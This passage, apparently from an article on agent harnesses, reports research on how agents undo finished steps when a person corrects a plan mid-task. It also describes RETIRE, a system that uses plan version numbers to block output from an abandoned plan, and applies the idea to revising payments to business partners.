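| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.92 |

Overall, undoing from the first conflict scored about as well as a full restart but discarded an average of 0.78 finished steps instead of 11.41. Much of that difference arose because the correction always arrived right after the first conflicting step, when there was little to undo. In scripted runs where the correction came after all the costly steps, undoing from the first conflict discarded an average of 2.10 steps, compared with 7.67 for a full restart.

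The prediction based on the ratio holds only in part. Corrections were clearly easiest when every action was harmless or exactly reversible. At lower ratios, the score gap between undoing from the first conflict and knowing the change from the start didn't widen as the ratio fell. The gap was 0.77 points at a ratio of 0.75 and 0.44 at a ratio of 0.25. (The paper's text gives 0.87 for the last figure, which doesn't match its table.) At the two lowest ratios, undoing the conflicting step scored no better than carrying on without undoing anything.

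Results were weaker with Claude Haiku 4.5: undoing from the first conflict scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the correction, while a full restart scored 2.48. Keeping earlier work is worth trying, but the harness still has to check the result, especially when other people have already received messages or money.

The published algorithm also undoes the later steps in their original order, but a harness with real tools should undo them in reverse order, as a saga does.

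### Revoking the old plan before the new one acts

When a person corrects an agent, the old and new plans also coexist for a time. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the software that runs language models. When an agent's harness aborts a model request, some of the model's output may already be waiting in a queue. In 18 trials, 170 tokens from the abandoned plan still reached the recipient after the abort.

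Their system, RETIRE, gives each plan a version number and follows the rule "revoke first, preserve second". A correction raises the current number, and the software then rejects any output that carries an older one, even if the model produced it before the correction. After that, the new plan takes over the stored context that is still valid. No obsolete tokens got through in the same test.

The difference grew when corrections came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed two minutes of recorded interruptions to coding agents, in which the plan changed 24 times. Ordinary aborts let 40,499 obsolete tokens through, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. With RETIRE, all nine produced output and no obsolete output got through. The version checks slowed normal text generation by about 1%.

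RETIRE controls only the model's output and stored context, and leaves external actions to the harness. But the harness can apply the same rule to payments, much as a database uses fencing numbers to reject late writes from a slow worker. When the bookkeeper changes the amount from 2,000 to 1,500 euros, the harness first revokes the old plan's permission to pay. It then checks the outcome of any payment already in progress before letting the new plan act.

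The agent also needs the operation record to make the new plan. Otherwise, it might send 1,500 euros to all four partners, leaving the first two with 3,500 euros each. After checking the record, the agent can propose either withdrawing the two old payments before sending four new ones, or paying the other two partners 1,500 euros each and asking the first two to return 500 each. The bookkeeper can then choose, and the operation stays open until all four partners have the same amount.
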